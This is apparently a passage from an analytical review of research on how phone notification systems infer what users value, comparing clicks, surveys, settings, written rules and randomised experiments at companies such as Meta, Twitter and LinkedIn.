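PrefMiner's predictions were no better when they included whether someone was sitting, walking or driving. Zheng, Weng and colleagues (2025) got a different result in *PersoNo* when they looked at what people were trying to do. Their 18 participants, aged 18 to 27, wore a headset that places virtual objects in the real room. They coloured in drawings, brainstormed and did a reading test while messages appeared in front of them. The researchers took the messages from a public collection and attached the names of each participant's friends and supervisors.

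Each person also rated 90 messages for urgency on a laptop, away from the tasks. In the headset they received 108 more, and the software counted a message as urgent if they pressed "Reply" within 30 seconds. A language model then wrote a profile of each person from either the laptop examples or the headset examples, and other copies of the model used the profile to predict which of 18 later messages the person would answer within 30 seconds.

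| What the profile was based on | Correct predictions | Urgent messages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings on the laptop | 74.7% | 43.2% |
| Replies in the headset | 75.9% | 55.0% |
| Replies in the headset, with the task | 81.5% | 38.1% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that ratings can replace behavioural data because the first two rows of the table don't differ significantly. But with 18 people, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The software also scored every prediction against what people did in the headset, so the table shows how well ratings predict replies, but not whether either captures what people care about. Li's study addressed the more relevant question for an operator that claims to show people what matters.

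Adding the task improved the predictions by 5.6 percentage points, or one more message out of 18 for each person. The gain is small and comes from a small laboratory study, but participants' explanations support it. Fourteen of the 18 participants said they answered differently depending on the task. Some held back when they needed to concentrate, and three answered more because the task bored them. Eight gave priority to supervisors and three to friends.

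Boredom makes it harder to infer importance from replies. Ana might answer a friend within ten seconds during a dull meeting but after two hours during a good film, although the friend matters equally in both cases. One participant ignored some important messages more or less at random, so that people wouldn't assume he or she was always available. A phone would need information about that policy to interpret the missing replies correctly.

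Telling the model to consider the task didn't help every version of the software. When the model had only people's general descriptions of how they respond, the instruction reduced its accuracy from 73.5% to 67.9%. The researchers suspect that the descriptions were too broad, so the model relied on assumptions about people in general, such as that nobody wants a message while reading. Some participants found the reading dull and were glad to get a message.

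### Why people respond so quickly

A fast response can reflect the sender's expectations more than the recipient's priorities. For *An In-Situ Study of Mobile Phone Notifications* (2014), Pielot, Church and de Oliveira logged a week of notifications in early 2013 on the phones of 15 people in Europe and North America. They recorded 6,854, or about 65 per person per day. Participants typically looked at notifications within minutes, even with the phone on silent, and one of the main reasons they gave was social pressure to answer personal messages. Half thought others expected a reply within a few minutes.

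Response-time logs do not record how participants felt about their notifications, and those feelings were mixed. More notifications were associated with more negative emotions, but more messages and social updates were also associated with feeling more connected to other people.

Participants gave these accounts in a diary they filled in the next morning. The researchers chose this method to avoid adding notifications of their own, and it also let them cover late-night messaging. But participants had to remember a day of about 65 alerts, and the irritating ones are probably easier to recall than the ones that worked. Only 15 of the 27 people who started met the study's strict requirements, and people who can keep a daily diary for a week may also be more conscientious about their messages than most.

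In *AttenTrack*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) relied less on people's memory by having an app send a short survey ten seconds after a real notification arrived. The survey named the notification. People rated how focused they were, then reported what they had done with the notification and why. The researchers treat a response as the sum of a part that depends on the person's attention, a part that depends on the notification, and an unexplained remainder.

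The researchers used a language model to help sort the reasons, and traced about 55% of responses to the person's own state. A notification's features mattered more when people weren't concentrating. If this holds generally, more than half of an operator's behavioural data on Ana reflects her state when the notification came, and the operator would need to separate that from how much she wanted the notification. Asking people at the time has its own bias. The app kept only the latest survey when several came close together, and a person who is too busy to deal with notifications may well be too busy for a survey about them.

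The study didn't collect notification content or ask people to rate importance, so it doesn't update Visuri's figures. No larger study since 2025 seems to have repeated Visuri's comparison. The best estimate of how often people swipe away important notifications therefore still comes from 40 volunteers in 2017, before many of today's features for sorting notifications by content existed.

### Important, or worth an interruption

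Knowing how important a notification is also isn't enough to decide whether a phone should interrupt its user. A yearly tax statement is important to Ana, but she doesn't want it to make a sound at dinner. A text that says "I'm outside" hardly matters by the next morning, but it's useless if it doesn't interrupt her. Visuri's users rated importance afterwards, when they knew how things had turned out. Ana might give a false fraud alert a 1 and still want her bank to interrupt her the next time.

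This is why the diary app asked about timing separately. In principle, the researchers would show an important notification at once if the timing was good and hold it until the user next picked up the phone if the timing was bad. But their filter could only show or hide, so they combined the two ratings into one score, with 70% of the weight on importance and 30% on timing, and hid anything below 3. Suppose Ana swiped away both of her messages after reading them, and rated them like this:

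| | Importance | Timing | Score | What the filter learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax statement at dinner | 5 | 0 | 3.5 | Show |
| "I'm outside" | 2 | 5 | 2.9 | Hide |

Both ratings are sincere, but the filter learns the wrong thing from each because it treats whether a notification should make a sound and whether it should stay in the list as one question. Ana would answer the two differently, and better data about her preferences wouldn't correct this. Her statement should go in the list silently, and her friend's text should make a sound and then disappear.

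Lin, Su and colleagues (2021), in *Put it on the Top, I'll Read it Later*, asked 34 smartphone users in what order they wanted their notifications displayed and in what order they dealt with them. The two orders differed in three main ways. As the title suggests, someone might want a notification at the top so that they don't forget it, even though they don't intend to open it yet. A phone that based its display order on the order in which people open notifications would move that one down the list.

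Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *I Want It to Do More Than Deliver*, cite earlier research showing that users consider few types of notification both important and time-sensitive. If so, a phone that could identify those types could interrupt people rarely and still alert them to most of what they need to see promptly. In the paper's own interviews with 13 users, participants complained of too many notifications but hesitated to reduce them for fear of missing something critical. One said that muting a source could lead to repeatedly opening the app to check for new messages.

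After someone mutes a chat, they open the app more often. A phone that ranks apps by use would therefore move that app's notifications up the list just after its user had asked for fewer of them.

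## What people say when asked, and how far to trust it

An operator could ask Ana what she wants instead of inferring it from her clicks. Her survey answers, changes to settings and instructions to a language model are all stated preferences. These have faults too, but different ones from clicks. They depend on how the operator words the question and how much effort answering takes, and people don't always act on what they said.

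### One question about one item

Social media companies have asked such questions for years, mostly about posts and videos. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report what 18 people from industry and universities agreed on at a day-long workshop that included people from seven large platforms. One topic was the item-level survey, a question about a specific item, such as "Is this post worth your time?"

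A platform usually shows the question to a small random sample of users. This is an advantage over clicks, most of which can come from a few very active people. A survey can also separate motives that look the same in a log. If someone likes a photo of a singer at an awards ceremony, they may care about the singer, the ceremony or the dress, and the platform can ask which. Similarly, Ana's phone could ask whether she wanted this morning's medicine reminder, and a "yes" would correct the impression from her swipe that she didn't.

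The wording of a question strongly affects the answer. Workshop participants had often found that people answer quite differently when asked about their own anger at a post than when asked about other people's. Ana might truthfully say both that she enjoyed a suggested video and that it was a poor use of her evening. The operator sets the standard for judging the video by choosing whether to ask about her enjoyment or her use of time.

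An operator can also word a question to get the result it wants. Cunningham and colleagues write that a platform can try different questions until it finds an innocuous one that justifies a more controversial change. They cite a claim by former Facebook employees that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Reducing misinformation may be a good aim, but if the claim is true, the company had chosen that aim before it asked anyone.

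Several participants added that it is hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, since most things are worth a moment of someone's time. If Ana gives 5 to the fraud alert, the medicine reminder and her sister's message, and 4 to the video, the operator learns that the video comes last but not how to order the other three. YouTube has used a scale from "not good" through three grades of good to "absolutely outstanding". This probably spreads the answers out, but it suits videos better than notifications, since few people would call a medicine reminder outstanding.

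### What a correlation of 0.2 means for one person

Nobody will answer a question about every notification, so an operator has to predict most of the answers with a model trained on the surveys that people do complete. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using item-level surveys. One reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with users' actual answers, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

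Predictions that weak account for only about 4% of the variation in the answers. If predictions and answers both follow a bell curve, the model will correctly pick which of two random notifications Ana would rate higher about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. If the phone picks out the tenth of her notifications with the highest predictions, she would rate about 64% of them above average. Even with a correlation of 0.5, the model would order only two in three pairs correctly.

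That can be worth having for a company with a billion users, because a small improvement in the average adds up. For Ana, choosing between two notifications, it is barely better than chance. It could be even less useful to her, because some people give high marks to everything, and a model could predict answers fairly well by identifying those people, without being able to predict which of Ana's notifications she would put first.

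The low figure is partly due to the survey answers themselves, though. If Ana would rate the same notification 4 today and 5 tomorrow, no model can predict her answers perfectly, and when nearly all answers are 4 or 5, there is little variation to predict. The figure also comes from a single unnamed platform, which said better results were possible in some cases. Several platforms found the same model worked better for some kinds of content than for others, so a model might do well on fraud alerts and badly on messages from friends. If Meta's prediction that a user "wants" a notification does rest on surveys, it could still be wrong about a particular notification nearly as often as it is right.

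### Settings that people leave alone

A setting ought to be better evidence than a survey answer, because Ana has to live with what she chooses. But most platforms at the workshop said that only a few percent of their users touch the ranking controls, apart from following accounts. One platform had shown that prompting people and making controls easier to find could raise use up to tenfold. If so, low use partly reflects how hard the controls are to find.

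The clearest figures on defaults concern like counts, which show how many people liked a post. Cunningham and colleagues quote an internal Meta document from 2021 that became public through a lawsuit by Massachusetts. When people had to opt in to hiding like counts, 0.72% hid them. When Meta hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden, which implies that the other 65% switched them back on.

Suppose the two groups of people were otherwise alike, and that nobody rejects a setting just because it is the default. Then the figures divide users into three groups:

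| What the user does | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Hides like counts under either default | 0.72% |
| Shows like counts under either default | 65% |
| Keeps whichever setting Meta chose | About 34% |

On these figures, about two-thirds of the people who left the counts visible would have shown them under either default, but only about 2% of those who left them hidden would have hidden them under either default. So an untouched setting can be fair evidence of what someone wants or almost none, and a company that has tried only one default can't tell which.

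The 34% may still have cared about the setting. Some may not have noticed it, and others may have meant to change it and never got round to it. Some may have tried hidden counts for the first time and found they liked them. According to 2022 Meta documents cited in the same lawsuit, young users rarely changed their notification settings and described trying to as "overwhelming". People who find a menu overwhelming may care very much about what is in it. Nor have they consented to the default in any strong sense, since consent requires at least knowing that there was a choice.

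No court has yet ruled on the evidence in that case. Massachusetts filed its complaint in October 2023 (Mondaq, *Commonwealth v. Meta*). It alleges that Meta designed Instagram to be addictive for children, and complains of excessive notifications, among other features (Legal Newsline, *Instagram addiction lawsuit gets green light from Mass. SC*). Meta denies the allegations (Financial Express, *Legal blow to Meta as US court backs youth addiction claims*). In April 2026 the state's highest court let the case go ahead, but it considered only whether Section 230, a federal law that protects internet companies from liability for what their users post, barred it. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn’t Need to Repeal Section 230* (2026) attacks the court's reading of that law. Meta has again asked the trial judge to dismiss the complaint (Law360, *Meta Tries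 Again To End Mass. Instagram Addiction Case*). In July a judge agreed to schedule a trial without a jury for May 2027 (Manganis, 2026, *Meta Set For 2027 Trial In Mass. Social Media Addiction Case*).

### What people change when someone helps them

If people leave settings alone because changing them is hard, they should change more when they get help. Janzen and McGrenere (2022), in *Reflective Spring Cleaning*, tested this with 21 Android users who felt they received a lot of notifications. They had first asked 140 people which of 20 possible changes they would accept, such as silencing personal notifications during working hours, and kept seven that at least half had accepted.

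The 21 participants then logged their notifications for two weeks and looked at charts of them with a researcher on a video call. The charts showed what kinds of app sent the notifications, who the senders were and whether the notifications arrived during working hours. Each participant saw at least three suggestions that suited their data, and the chart marked the notifications each suggestion would have affected.

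Only nine people (43%) accepted a suggestion, although 75% had said in the earlier survey that they would silence non-work notifications at work. If participants had accepted each of three suggestions independently with a chance of one half, about 88% would have accepted at least one. That figure is only a rough guide because real decisions aren't independent, but the actual share was far lower. Janzen and McGrenere suspect that the gap between the survey and people's behaviour is partly because saying yes in a survey carries no risk. Another participant dropped out over concern that silencing non-work notifications would disrupt a small business.

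The other twelve all made changes of their own, such as deleting games or muting group chats. People had overestimated how readily they would accept particular suggestions, but they were quite willing to change something once they could see their own data and had someone to show them the menus. Two weeks later, 13 of the 21 said their experience of notifications had improved. Ordinary users without a researcher on the call would probably change less.

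Eighteen of the 21 had underestimated how many notifications they got, so their choices after seeing the charts were better informed. But the charts may also have influenced what they wanted. One participant had never silenced group chats because they weren't "that bothersome", but decided to after seeing how much space they took up. A chart of totals makes frequent notifications look like the problem. Ana's daily medicine reminder would barely show on it and her sister's chatty messages would form a tall bar, but the heights would have little to do with how much she cares about either. People can sometimes correct for this. Another participant was alarmed by the number of texts from one sender, then realised the sender was a work contact and was satisfied.

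### Rules and instructions in users' own words

A list of suggestions limits what people can say. In *Understanding User Preferences towards Rule-based Notification Deferral*, Auda, Weber and colleagues (2018) let 16 people write their own rules for a week. Each rule applied to one app and could suppress its notifications, delay them to a set time or put them in a daily summary. People could restrict a rule to certain hours or to notifications that did or didn't contain certain words.

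They wrote 103 rules, and 35 of these were for messaging apps, more than for any other kind. People most wanted to hold back notifications from these apps, even though a phone that ranked apps by use would probably put them near the top. They did this selectively. They used the name of a group chat to mute it until the evening, or silenced a person during work but still let through messages on an important subject. Some delayed private emails until after work and late work emails until the next morning.

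More than half of the rules (55) delayed notifications or collected them in a summary. The people who wrote these rules wanted the notifications, but later. From clicks alone, a model might learn that someone ignores a group chat at eleven in the morning, but not whether they wanted to see it at six.

Most participants had technical backgrounds, and teaching each of them how the app worked took about 30 minutes. They said they were less annoyed and valued the control, but Auda and colleagues didn't measure how often a rule caught something its author wanted. A week is also too short for many rules to go out of date.

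With a language model, people can say what they want in a sentence instead of filling in forms. For *From Overwhelmed to Overview* (2025), Chen, Wang and colleagues released an Android app that sent a user's notifications to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, for a summary. Users could replace the standard instruction with their own, and 17 of the 79 adults who received at least one summary (22%) did so. On most platforms only a few percent of people use the controls, but these users had gone out of their way to install such an app.

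They wrote 54 distinct instructions in total, most often to filter notifications. One was for the model to ignore anything from Discord, a chat service, about the game Genshin Impact.

Even so, 57 of the 79 had stopped using the app within three days. Some may have had too little to summarise, since about a third of the summaries they requested by hand covered five notifications or fewer. Interviews with 20 people suggested another reason: the summaries left out things they needed. One person's summary mentioned a city's weather and "feels-like" temperature but omitted the number. Another person wanted to know only that an invoice had come, without any details from the invoice app. How much detail people wanted depended on whether they could guess the content and how critical they thought it might be.

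Few people would think to write these considerations down. Chen and colleagues found that users' instructions didn't mention them, and suggest that they may be hard to put into words. One user needed four attempts to write an instruction to skip outdated weather forecasts but describe the latest in detail. Current models follow instructions much better than GPT-3.5 did, but the user still has to supply the missing information. If Ana writes "put health first", she probably won't think of hay fever tablets, or of colleagues who can see her screen, until the phone makes a mistake involving one of them.

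### Choosing for an imagined person

People may also describe themselves as they would like to be. To reduce this problem, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, asked young Americans to build a news feed for somebody else. They collected their data in late 2024 from people aged 18 to 24 who used social media for news.

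Participants had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. Then they saw eight different posts from the same categories and divided ten coins among them according to how much they wanted similar content in their ideal feed. Coins avoid the bunching of ratings at 4 and 5, because giving more to one post means giving less to another. Participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but didn't engage with them significantly more.

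The researchers interviewed only people who had engaged with a low-quality post after giving one coin or less to its category. Their figures imply that 34 of the 38 people who reached that stage met this test, and the other four were excluded. The test is easy to meet, so the high share may overstate how often people engage with what they say they don't want. Ten coins over eight posts is 1.25 each, so someone who spread whole coins as evenly as possible would give a single coin to six of the posts. Someone who gives one coin may therefore want to see some of that content, not avoid it.

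The final sample was 20 people. Each chose one of three invented characters: a 24-year-old liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a 21-year-old conservative. They said what values should guide that character's feed, then chose and ordered posts from a set of 15. Finally, they compared their feed with one that ranked the same posts by their engagement on Facebook.

The feeds participants built had less in common with the engagement feed than random selections did, and put more trustworthy sources at the top. They contained a similar mix of political views, so choosing by stated values didn't exclude opposing ones. Participants also found their own feeds more satisfying, which is unsurprising, as they had just spent part of an hour making them. The engagement feed reflected what Facebook's users as a whole had reacted to, so a feed based on each participant's own clicks might have been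 closer to what they built.

Participants were also choosing for a character rather than for themselves, so they could include worthy but dull posts without having to read the resulting feed. They knew only a few lines about the character, and had to fill in the rest with ideas about what an activist or a conservative ought to read. The researchers wanted judgements about how a feed should work, rather than personal tastes, and asked participants to name values before choosing any posts. The results are good evidence of what these 20 people think a responsible feed looks like.

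If Ana arranged a friend's notifications, she would probably put the medicine reminder first and remove the comedy videos. The same arrangement might be right for her own phone, and she might see that more clearly when choosing for her friend, whose videos don't tempt her. Or she might be removing the best half-hour of her friend's day. To find out which, researchers could ask people to curate a feed for themselves as well, have them use it for a month, and ask what they would change.

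### Combining answers with clicks

Statements are most useful where behaviour is ambiguous. Suppose Ana values half of the kinds of notification she gets. Asked whether she wants a particular kind, she says yes to 90% of those she values and 30% of those she doesn't. As in the earlier example, she clicks 40% of the notifications she values and 20% of the rest. If mistakes in her answers are unrelated to mistakes in her clicks, the evidence combines like this:

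| What the operator knows | Probability that Ana values the notification |
|---|---|
| She clicked it | 67% |
| She said she wants this kind | 75% |
| She said she wants this kind, and clicked it | 86% |
| She said she doesn't want this kind, but clicked it | 22% |

She clicks her medicine reminder equally often whether she values it or not, so her clicks would add nothing to the 75% her answer would give. Statements can help even when they are rare. In a 2022 analysis cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Facebook users gave negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Yet when Facebook used feedback such as closing a post to predict dislikes, and included that prediction in its ranking, answers to the "worth your time" question improved by 3.3%.

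The last row of the table assumes that Ana answers candidly. If she is a little ashamed of the comedy videos, she might say no to 60% of the kinds she values. A "no" followed by a click would then leave the probability at 63%, and an operator that believed her would take away something she enjoys.

Agreement between a user's choices and her clicks can also mislead, because both can have the same cause. Suppose Google's organizer silences Ana's news alerts by default. She clicks fewer of them because she no longer hears them arrive, and she hasn't changed the setting because she has never found it. The low click rate and the unchanged setting would both suggest that she doesn't care about the news, even though Google's default produced them.

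## Experiments that change what is sent or shown

An operator can run a randomised experiment to find out whether people ignore news alerts because their phones silence the alerts or because the news doesn't interest them. The operator silences news alerts for one random group of users, leaves the sound on for another, and later compares the groups. Because assignment is random, a difference too large to be chance must come from the silencing. The conclusions anyone can draw depend on which outcome the operator compares, and most published experiments on notifications compare clicks and visits.

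### Opens, visits and active users

A model that predicts only whether a user will open a notification gives an operator no reason to hold any back, because even a poor notification has some chance of being opened and an unsent one has none. The harm comes later, when annoyed users start to ignore the app or turn its notifications off.

O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Should I send this notification?*, tried to account for that later harm in Twitter's decision to send. Twitter's logs showed that people were less likely than usual to open a notification if they had ignored the last few, and more likely if they had opened them. The researchers assumed that part of this pattern was causal, because people learn to stop looking after a run of dull notifications. They couldn't tell from the logs how large that part was, since someone who ignores everything on weekdays and opens everything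 at weekends would produce the same pattern without having learned anything. So they tried several values for that share, from 20% to 60%, and for each one calculated how likely an open had to be before sending a notification was worth the risk to later ones.

The policies ran for 33 days on random groups of users. The figures below are changes relative to a hand-tuned rule that sent a notification if its predicted chance of being opened passed a fixed threshold.

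| Policy | Notifications sent | Share opened | Daily active users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send everything, up to the daily limit | +16.8% | −12.0% | +0.41% |
| Send everything, with the limit raised by two | +25.0% | −15.5% | +0.50% |
| Learned policy, 20% cause and effect | −5.8% | +8.0% | +0.20% |
| Learned policy, 40% cause and effect | −13.1% | +14.5% | −0.34% |

Multiplying the first two columns of figures gives the change in total opens. Sending everything up to the limit produced about 2.8% more opens from 16.8% more notifications, so users opened the extra notifications only about a sixth as often as the usual ones. But this policy brought in more daily users than the best learned policy. An operator that cared only about daily users would have raised the limit and sent everything up to it.

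O'Brien and colleagues favour the 20% version because it beat the old rule on every measure while interrupting people less. They found no significant change under any policy in how many users kept push notifications on, but they note that people rarely change that setting, so even a large experiment can miss a real effect. They also concede that opening a notification doesn't guarantee that a user gets any value from it.

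Prabhakar, Yuan and colleagues' *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how LinkedIn's engineers combined several aims into one objective. It adds points for each visit to the site and for the predicted chance of a click, and subtracts points for each notification sent. The software learned from a week of past records instead of by trial and error on users. Software trained this way can overrate actions that are rare in the records. A version with no safeguard against this sent 7.7% more notifications than LinkedIn's existing system, and weekly active users fell by 0.69%. A version with a safeguard sent 1.7% fewer notifications than the existing system, while visits rose by 0.24%, weekly active users by 0.18% and the click rate by 2.3%. LinkedIn then released that version to all users.

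Sending more notifications increased the number of active users at Twitter but reduced it at LinkedIn. These results are compatible because the LinkedIn software that sent more was also worse at choosing what to send.

Operators still use much the same measures. *HGenPush* (2026), a test at Kuaishou, reports a 1.0% rise in click rate, 0.126% more daily users and 0.095% more time in the app. *TIM* (2024), which tested when to send a video app's notifications, reports similar gains. It also checked "user satisfaction" by requiring the share of users switching notifications off to stay roughly level. That share rose by 0.448%, which was not statistically significant. Like unsubscribing, switching notifications off reveals only irritation strong enough to make people act.

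### What a notification adds

Instagram sends some people a daily digest of their friends' stories. It used to decide who got one by predicting clicks, and Meta noticed in 2022 that a large portion of the digests were going to people who already used Instagram a lot. Many of them would have seen the same stories anyway. The engineers therefore switched to a quantity called uplift, the difference that sending a notification makes:

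Uplift = P(active if sent) − P(active if dropped)

Here is an invented comparison between Ana, who opens Instagram every morning, and Ben, who opens it about once a week.

| | Chance of a click | Active that day if sent | Active that day if dropped | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 98% | 98% | 0 points |
| Ben | 10% | 22% | 14% | 8 points |

A click model would choose Ana over Ben. If Instagram sent 1,000 digests to people like Ana, it would get 500 clicks but no additional active users. Sending 1,000 to people like Ben would get only 100 clicks, but 80 people would use Instagram that day who otherwise wouldn't have.

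Nobody can observe uplift for a single notification, because Instagram either sends it or drops it. To estimate uplift, the engineers dropped half of the eligible digests at random and trained a model on the difference between people who got one and people who didn't. Meta reports that the new model sent substantially fewer digests than the click model with no decline in engagement, but gives no figures for either.

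*A State Transition Model for Mobile Notifications via Survival Analysis* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues at LinkedIn, 2019) applied the same subtraction to badges, the small numbers on an app's icon. The researchers estimated the two probabilities from ordinary records of how long people took to return, rather than by withholding badges at random, so the estimate depends more heavily on the model being right. The model predicted that a new badge adds less if the last one came recently or the icon already shows a high number.

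They then tested the model in a week-long randomised trial. Holding less urgent notifications until the predicted gain was large enough raised visits by 1.86% and the click rate by 2.5%, compared with sending them at once. The trial also tested a cruder rule, which held them until the icon showed no more than one item. The published figures imply that this rule raised visits by about 1.2% but lowered the click rate by about 2%, so an operator could call it a success based on visits or a failure based on click rate.

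Uplift is a much better estimate of a notification's effect on engagement, but it doesn't measure value, and in some cases it is high when the notification works against what the user values. Suppose Ben used to spend two hours a day on Instagram and has cut down on purpose. He now rarely opens the app unprompted, but a digest can still draw him back, so an uplift model would rank him as an ideal person to notify. The click model would have sent him few notifications.

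The problem is the choice of outcome, since an operator can calculate uplift for anything it can measure. Ana's medicine reminder might raise her chance of taking her tablet from 60% to 95%, and her chance of opening the medicine app from 3% to 5%. The uplift is 35 percentage points for taking the tablet and 2 for opening the app, but the app records only whether she opens it unless she confirms her doses.

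### How people feel with fewer interruptions

Researchers outside the companies have asked people how changes to their notifications affected them. *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (Fitz et al., 2019) reports a two-week experiment with 237 smartphone users. An app delivered some people's notifications in batches, blocked other people's altogether and left a control group's unchanged. Participants filled in a survey every day. Those who got three batches a day felt more attentive, more productive, in a better mood and more in control of their phones than the control group did. Those who got no notifications had few of these benefits and reported more anxiety and fear of missing out.

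That pattern is hard to explain if notifications are only a nuisance, because people who received none should then have done best. It suggests that people want the contents of notifications but dislike the constant interruption. However, participants knew how their phones were behaving, and some may have reported feeling calm because they expected batches to be calming. With 237 people split into several groups, the study could reliably detect only fairly large differences, of roughly half a standard deviation or more.

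Batching also treats every notification alike. If the batches come at nine, two and seven o'clock, a fraud alert that the bank sends at five past nine waits almost five hours. Three batches a day might improve Ana's average mood and still delay a notification she needed immediately.

Pielot and Rello (2017), in *Productive, Anxious, Lonely*, asked 30 volunteers to turn off notifications on all their devices for 24 hours. They felt less distracted and more productive. Some also became anxious because they could no longer reply as fast as others expected, and they felt less connected to their friends. About two-thirds said they intended to change how they managed notifications, and two years later half of the participants were still keeping to their plans. People who volunteer to give up notifications for a day are hardly typical, but the study is unusually good evidence of what these participants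 want on reflection, because they had tried the alternative and many kept to their decisions.

In *Beyond the Buzz* (2024), Dekker and colleagues had people disable notifications for a week and found no significant reduction in screen time or in how often participants checked their phones. An operator who tracked only those measures would conclude that the notifications had made no difference, even if people's days felt quite different without them.

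The Engaging News Project's *Mobile News Notifications* assigned people to receive alerts from CNN or BuzzFeed News. Afterwards, 17% of those aged 18 to 29 said they were very likely to keep the alerts, compared with 27% of those aged 30 to 49 and 37% of those aged 50 or over. Others may have been fairly likely to keep them, so these figures don't show how many people wanted the alerts to stop. But if most of the people who didn't say "very likely" left the alerts on out of inertia, an operator's records would list them as subscribers too.

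All of these studies changed how many notifications people got, or when. None compared a ranking based on clicks with one based on what people said they cared about. The closest experiments to that comparison are on social media feeds.

### Feeds ranked by what people say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the posts that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm chose for people with the posts they would have seen in chronological order. The algorithm's choices were more emotional and more hostile to political opponents, and users said these posts made them feel worse about the other side. They did not prefer the political posts it had picked. Reordering the posts by what users said they wanted reduced anger and hostility, but may also have shown them more posts that agreed with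 their own politics. Nobody used the reordered feed day to day, so the study can't show whether people would have kept liking it.

In a newer method, users state their values directly. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) starts from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 for how strongly it expresses each value. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the software multiplies the scores by the weights and adds the results. If Ana set caring to 1 and pleasure to −0.5, a friend's appeal for a food bank that scored 5 on caring and 2 on pleasure would get 4 points. A comedy clip that scored 0 on caring and 6 on pleasure would get −3.

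In the first experiment, 141 people in the United States filled in a questionnaire about their values. They then saw two versions of their own X feed side by side, one in X's usual order and one ranked by a value they had rated highly, and had to pick the one with more content reflecting that value. They were right in 76% of trials, and 37% of people got all four of their trials right, compared with about 6% expected from guessing. Accuracy varied widely between values. Everyone recognised the feed ranked by concern for nature, but people did no better than chance with the one ranked by avoiding upsetting others.

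In a second experiment, 250 users set the weights themselves with sliders. They could still recognise the resulting feed, though less easily as they combined more values. The order of posts in their feeds was almost unrelated to X's order. The average rank correlation was 0.06, so about 53% of pairs of posts appeared in the same order in both, compared with 50% for a random shuffle.

These results are directly relevant to the condition that Ana should be able to recognise a value in what the system does, but they don't show that anyone was better off. Participants had to identify a feed, and a person can correctly identify the one full of posts about tradition without wanting to read it. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that what people want to see may differ from what they value in life. The software was also limited to rearranging posts that X had already selected for engagement.

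Other experiments leave less of the choice to users. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) lists several. One tool lets people rerank a feed by 78 qualities, such as wisdom and usefulness. In a separate study, researchers reranked feeds to reduce partisan animosity. The researchers chose that value themselves, though reducing animosity may well be good for everyone.

Lasting effects on well-being have been very hard to find. Cunningham and colleagues report that even substantial ranking changes typically shift broad measures such as life satisfaction by less than 0.05 standard deviations. A company needs about 6,300 people in each of two groups to detect an effect that small reliably. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people after it changed its ranking to favour "meaningful social interactions", and found no difference in general well-being between people with the new ranking and a group that had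 kept the old one for six months. An Instagram study found that hiding like counts reduced reports of unfavourable comparison with others by 2% but had no effect on well-being. One platform at the workshop said that "a narrow scope works". An operator can more easily show that it has reduced unwanted messages from strangers than that it has made people happier.

### From a feed to an interruption

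Some of this applies to notifications too. If people can recognise their values in a feed, they could probably recognise them in a list of alerts, and the gap found between what people engage with and what they say they prefer doesn't seem specific to X. But a feed's ranking only affects what Ana sees first after she has chosen to open it, whereas a notification can interrupt her during a conversation.

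Mistakes also do more harm in notifications than in a feed. If a feed puts a good post in fiftieth place, Ana misses it, but there will be others tomorrow. If her phone buries the fraud alert, no other notification makes up for it. A feed can therefore do well by being right on average, while a notification system has to be right about a few rare items, which hardly affect the results of an experiment that compares averages.

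The scoring method may not work for notifications, because it measures whether a text expresses a value, and a notification can serve a value without expressing any. For example, "Your 8 a.m. tablet is due" doesn't mention caring or security. A greeting-card shop's advertisement about how much mothers do for us might well score higher than "Call me when you can" from Ana's sister. The software would have to take into account what a message means for Ana, as well as what it is about.

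Operators see a similar gap between notification tests and ranking tests. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, August 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities agreed on at a workshop about predicting long-run effects from short experiments. They generally thought that a formula for such predictions works only among experiments of the same class. A formula built from notification tests could be very misleading if applied to a ranking change.

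### Weeks against years

Those predictions matter because companies rarely wait for long-run results. A survey of 13 organisations, cited by Sigerson and colleagues, found that most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less. Four longer experiments show what can happen after two weeks. The first two come from Cunningham and colleagues, and the others from Sigerson's workshop.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
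|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranks "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% at three weeks | Recovered by three months, and higher than in a group without the change |
| Facebook removes some measures of quality from its ranking | Posts seen up about 0.4% at one month | Overall activity lower after two years |
| Facebook sends only the more relevant notifications | Time spent down at first | Time spent up after a year |
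| Pinterest adds badges | Daily active users up 7% | Still up, but by 2.5% |

In the first three rows, a company that trusted the early result would have made the wrong choice even by its own commercial standard. The Facebook ranking test removed, among other things, the terms that penalise clickbait. Users in the test saw more posts for a while but eventually did less on Facebook.

A change that raises activity in a short experiment can lower it over a longer period. Suppose misleading notifications make each remaining user 2% more active but drive away an additional 0.2% of users every week. After four weeks, total activity is up 1.2%, and the experiment looks like a success. The gain is gone after ten weeks, and after a year activity is down 8%. A short test could easily miss such a small weekly loss, just as Twitter's test might have missed a change in how many people kept notifications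 on.

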